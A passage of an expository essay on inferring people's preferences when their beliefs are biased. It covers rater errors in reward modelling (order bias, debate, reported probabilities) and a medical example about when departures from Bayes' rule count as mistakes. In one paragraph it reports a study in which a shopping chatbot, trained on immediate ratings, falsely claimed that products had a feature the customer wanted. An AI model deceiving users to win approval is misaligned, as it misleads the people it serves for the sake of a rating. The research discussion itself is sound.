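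People who saw the crash video chose the careful drive more often than those who saw the good driving (p = 0.015). In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. The groups should have started with similar tastes, so a change in beliefs is a natural explanation, but a crash video might also make people care more about safety. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence.

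### Changing what raters see and report

Showing each pair in both orders lets a trainer remove an order effect as well as balance it. *DIAL* (2026) adds a term b to the Boltzmann model for this purpose:

log odds of picking A = score of A − score of B + b if A comes first, or − b if A comes second

If raters pick A 73% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the log odds are about 1 and 0. The real gap in scores is their average, 0.5, and the order bias b is half their difference, also 0.5. *DIAL* applies this method to language models that act as judges, not to people. The method can't correct an error that is the same in both orders, such as the conservative rater's.

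Another remedy is to show raters the case for both sides. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, this made people more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. Rahman and colleagues had better results with debates, in which two AI systems argued for opposite answers. Debates raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61% to 60%.

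Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments on little-known scientific developments, with 507 people in total. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate but barely changed with a single adviser, going from 51% to 49%. This comparison overstates the benefit of debate, because people who start at 41% would improve to 50% just by guessing. With about 100 people in each experiment, the final gap of nine points could also be due to chance.

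Trainers could also ask raters for probabilities. Suppose the conservative rater reports a 75% chance that the confident answer is right and picks it 82% of the time. In similar comparisons where the reported chance is 50%, the rater picks the confident answer 27% of the time. With β = 1, this gives two equations:

0.75 × value if right − value of cautious answer = 1.5

0.5 × value if right − value of cautious answer = −1

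The solution is 10 and 6, the rater's real values. If a fact-checker then finds that the confident answer is wrong, the trainer can score it 6 below the cautious one, whatever the rater believed. This works only if the rater chose between the answers using the same probabilities they reported.

The studies by Recchia, Rahman and Carro all collected probabilities or confidence ratings, but none used them to correct a reward. Carro and colleagues did find that more confident judgments were more often right. After the debates, 74% of judgments made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right, compared with 61% of all judgments. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) is less encouraging, because the presence of a fallacy in an argument affected people's confidence much less than it affected their ratings of the argument's logic.

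More evidence helps even a conservative rater, as it helped the conservative donor, and seeing the outcome can be especially strong evidence. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings given either right after the conversation or after the rater had seen a simulated result of the purchase. They scored each purchase −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer needed and up to 1 if it was the cheapest suitable product. Buying nothing scored 0.

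With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to customers fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. With simulated results, satisfaction and real benefit rose together. The simulator can work without seeing the conversation, so a chatbot can't improve the result by making a product sound better than it is. A language model acted as the rater during training, but the researchers also found that simulated results led to higher benefit and satisfaction in a study with human users.

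Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative examples of how the system currently behaves. Their simulations only partly support this. When a simulated agent moved at random half the time, it scored higher with raters who knew this (−7.4) than with raters who assumed it never did (−8.5). But when it moved at random only 10% of the time, it scored lower with raters who knew this (1.5) than with raters who assumed it never did (3.1).

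## Which departures from Bayes' rule count as mistakes?

To correct for a biased belief, a system needs a standard for what the person should have believed, usually Bayes' rule applied to the facts the observer knows. The system discounts choices that resulted from a departure from the rule if it treats the departure as an error, but preserves them if it treats the departure as part of what the person values. Someone therefore has to decide which departures are errors before the system corrects any.

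Suppose a patient has a lump of a kind that is harmless in 80% of cases. Two tests each give a bad result, which has an 80% chance of occurring if the lump is dangerous and a 20% chance if it is harmless. Under Bayes' rule, the two results lower the odds that the lump is harmless from 4:1 to 1:4, a probability of 20%. The patient still puts that probability at 50% and refuses an operation that would cure a dangerous lump.

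If the patient values a cure at 100 and the pain and risk of surgery at −60, refusing surgery makes sense given the patient's own belief, because the operation is worth 0.5 × 100 − 60 = −10. Given the Bayesian belief, it would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 60 = 20. An observer who assumes the patient holds the Bayesian belief will conclude that the patient values the pain and risk at −80 or lower.

| Reading of the patient's 50% | What lies behind it | Is the operation worth having? |
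|---|---|---|
| Poor updating | The patient gives the results half their weight (γ = 0.5) | Yes, it is worth 20 |
| Comfort in hope | The patient prefers to live with an optimistic belief | It depends on how much the hope is worth |
| Reasonable distrust | The patient sees a 14% chance that the laboratory's machine gives everyone a bad result | No, it is worth −10 |

The distrustful patient applies Bayes' rule correctly. If the patient has good reason to suspect the machine, the right answer is 50%, not the observer's 20%.

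### Would the patient revise the belief on reflection?

On one view, a departure is a mistake if the person would give it up after seeing it clearly. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) tested this idea on choices between lotteries. The researchers first offered 110 people, mostly students, a set of rules that could choose on their behalf. Under the transitivity rule, for example, someone who picked lottery A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. The participants then made 33 choices of their own, many designed to provoke violations. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their own choices, and could change either, both or neither.

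People adopted the six standard rules about 85% of the time and deliberately perverse opposites of those rules only about 10% of the time. Those who had adopted a rule still broke it in 30% of cases, compared with 24% for those who hadn't. In the 468 cases where people's choices conflicted with a standard rule, they changed their choices to fit the rule 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13% of the time and left the conflict in place 37% of the time.

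Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistaken choices, but their online follow-up with 500 participants gives a reason for doubt. It tested the independence rule, under which someone who prefers A to B should still prefer A when both are mixed with the same chance of a third lottery. People changed their choices to fit this rule in 31% of conflicts, and those who had adopted the opposite rule changed their choices to fit that one at the same rate. Some of them may have deferred to whatever rule was on the screen.

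Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. People were reliably more willing to change their choices to fit the standard rule than to fit its opposite in only two of the six cases. One was transitivity. The other was the rule that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B, and a new experiment with 451 people confirmed that result with smaller effects. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of more complicated rules even when someone points them out. If so, a patient who looks at the arithmetic and doesn't change their mind may not have understood it.

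The share of mistakes also depends on how researchers ask. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, left out the perverse rules and showed 237 people which payoffs of the two lotteries in a pair would occur together. In one pair, the first lottery has a slightly better chance of paying €9 and the same chance of paying €30. But there is a 20% chance that it pays nothing when the second pays €30, so someone who dreads regret might knowingly choose the second. Across four rules, about 70% of the violations that the researchers could classify clearly were intentional, meaning that the person broke the rule, declined to endorse it and kept breaking it after a chance to revise.

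All these experiments test rules for choosing between lotteries, not for updating beliefs. A similar experiment on updating seems feasible, because Noor and Yang break Bayesian updating down into four conditions on choices and show which conditions several well-known alternatives violate. Researchers could offer people the four conditions as rules.

On this view, the system should show the patient the figures and let them reconsider. If the patient moves to 20% and accepts the operation, the earlier refusal rested on a mistake about the lump, but it is still informative. Refusing at 50% means that the patient counts surgery as a loss of more than 50, and accepting at 20% means that they count it as a loss of less than 80. If the patient understands the figures, rejects Bayes' rule and still refuses, the system should respect the refusal. If the patient endorses the rule but won't apply it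 here, reflection hasn't settled whether they are making a mistake.

### Is Bayes' rule the right standard?

Psychologists have long argued over whether such departures should be called errors. Gigerenzer argued in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* that most supposed errors in probabilistic reasoning don't violate probability theory. Kahneman and Tversky (1996) defended their research against this criticism in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, and Gigerenzer (1996) replied in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*.

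Part of the dispute is about whether a single event has a correct probability. Some statisticians hold that probability applies only to repeated events, so there is no correct probability that a particular lump is harmless. Kahneman and Tversky object that this would excuse someone who gives a 99% probability both to an event and to its opposite. They also argue that a patient whose surgeon is 99% confident of a full recovery could fairly be upset to learn that the surgeon is right only 75% of the time when that confident. This argument seems decisive for medical choices, since the patient has to decide about one operation. According to *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, Gigerenzer's position is milder than his opponents suggest. He accepts that standards for single cases exist, but objects to researchers assuming without argument what they are.

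Gigerenzer's complaint that researchers ignore the content of a problem is stronger. The 80% figure covers everyone with this kind of lump, but the patient may be thinking of people of the same age with no family history, among whom 94% of lumps are harmless. Two bad results lower the odds that such a patient's lump is harmless from about 16 to 1 to about even. A researcher who starts from 80% would attribute conservatism to a patient who had reasoned correctly from a more relevant figure. Gigerenzer would therefore have the system find out how the patient understands the problem before correcting anything.

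How the system presents the figures also matters. Out of 1,000 people with such a lump, 200 have a dangerous one, and 128 of them get two bad results. Of the 800 with a harmless lump, 32 get two bad results. So 32 of the 160 people with two bad results, or 20%, have a harmless lump. Gigerenzer reports that counts like these roughly triple the share of people who reason as Bayes' rule requires. If the patient changes their estimate to 20% after seeing the counts, the original format probably prevented them from reaching that figure earlier.

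However, counts don't always help. Kahneman and Tversky cite an experiment in which people diagnosed 250 cases, with feedback after each. One disease was three times as common as the other, but people then judged what each symptom implied as if both diseases were equally common.

### A wrong answer from sensible thinking

Another way to defend an apparent bias is to argue that the person used limited time and attention well, even though the resulting belief is wrong. Researchers call this kind of explanation resource-rational. A resource-rational explanation of anchoring is that people start from a convenient number and adjust it until further thought is no longer worth the effort.

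Suppose the patient starts at 80%, each round of thought closes half the remaining gap to 20%, and the loss from an error is 100 times the square of the gap. The first round moves the belief to 50% and cuts the loss from 36 to 9. The second moves it to 35% and cuts the loss from 9 to 2.25. If the effort of each round is equivalent to a loss of 10, the patient does best to stop at 50%.

If errors matter ten times as much, it is worth continuing to 27.5%. This kind of anchoring should therefore shrink as the stakes rise, so it is a less likely explanation when a patient's life is at risk, unless fear or exhaustion makes thinking unusually hard. The patient also can't know exactly how much another round would help without already knowing the answer, so they have to decide when to stop based on experience with similar problems.

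A study listed in the NOMIS Foundation's *Publications in Bayes rule by NOMIS researchers* offers a related explanation of conservatism. It derives the best way to update with limited data and computation, and finds that people with little spare computing capacity may be unable to take in new evidence.

On this account, the system should do the arithmetic that the patient reasonably skipped to save effort, and use 20% to evaluate the operation. Saving effort is no reason to keep the wrong number when the system can work out a better one without any effort from the patient.

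### When people value the belief itself

Beliefs affect people's feelings as well as their decisions. Economists use the term anticipatory utility for the pleasure or dread people feel about the future. Motivated beliefs are ones people hold partly because they want to. The evidence that people update more readily on good news is mixed, but if this patient does, we can't cleanly separate what they believe from what they prefer.

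Suppose each percentage point of hope is worth 1 to the patient. Left alone, the patient has hope worth 50 and no operation. If the system persuades the patient that the right figure is 20%, the patient has hope worth 20 and an operation worth 20, for a total of 40, so the correction leaves the patient worse off by 10. If hope were worth half as much, the totals would be 25 without the correction and 30 with it, so the patient would gain.

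This undermines the method that worked for the ticket buyer, which assumed that news changes beliefs but not values. Bad news lowers the patient's belief and also takes away hope, which the patient enjoys. Many combinations of belief, fear of surgery and love of hope could then explain the refusal.

Some preferences never show up in choices, as the example of cake and a painful death showed. Kőszegi and Rabin explain why in *Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008), where h(x | X) is how happy someone is with option x when the available options are X. If a rational person picks x, we learn that x was the best option in X, but not whether the person would have been happier with a different set of options.

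Imagine that the patient would be happiest if the hospital never sent test results. Once a letter arrives, though, leaving it unopened feels cowardly, so the patient prefers to read it and will open every letter. Asking the patient whether the hospital should send them doesn't reveal this preference either, because saying no also feels cowardly. Kőszegi and Rabin give the similar example of someone who would enjoy living where smoking is impossible but would feel miserable about having chosen to move there.

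Kőszegi and Rabin recommend adding reasonable assumptions and other evidence, such as measures of happiness. If similar patients are happier when the hospital sends no letters, we can compare the two policies without deciding whether opening a letter is a mistake. They consider the usual assumptions good enough in many cases, but there seem to be specific reasons to doubt them in cases of serious illness.

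People can also be wrong about how they will feel. In their 2007 paper, Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment in which long-term heroin addicts would pay more for a future dose of a substitute drug when they were craving it than when they were satisfied. The patient might similarly overestimate how much it would hurt to lose hope.

A system that took this position would count the patient's comfort as a benefit, and would ask how much the patient wants to know before it presents any figures. It would still use 20% to predict what the lump will do, because the patient's hope doesn't change the risk. If the patient would rather not know, the system faces a conflict it can't resolve by calculation, because the patient can't give informed consent to an operation without learning why they need it.

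### Finding out which reading is right

A third test at another hospital would help to tell the readings apart. If it is as reliable as the first two were supposed to be, the patient's belief that the lump is harmless might change from 50% as follows:

| Reading | After a good result | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Poor updating (γ = 0.5) | 67% | 33% |
| Distrust of the first laboratory | 80% | 20% |
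| Correct updating from a starting figure of 94% | 80% | 20% |
| Comfort in hope | Up to 80% | Still near 50% |

A hopeful patient might also refuse the test. For someone who updates correctly, good and bad results are equally likely here, so the expected belief after the test is still 50%. Such a person has reason to refuse a free test out of hope only if a 30-point drop in belief hurts more than a 30-point rise helps.

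A patient who becomes more hopeful after a bad result may be reasoning well. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that two people with opposing beliefs can sometimes both reason well and still grow more confident in those beliefs after seeing the same data. For example, a patient might think that a high reading shows the immune system is fighting a lump. A system inferring the patient's preferences should ask what the patient thinks the test measures before attributing the optimism to wishful thinking.

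If no further test is possible, the system has to weigh the two possible errors. Suppose the only possible explanations are poor updating and well-founded distrust. Recommending the operation gains 20 for the patient in the first case and loses 10 in the second, so it is the better advice on average if the probability of poor updating is above one third.
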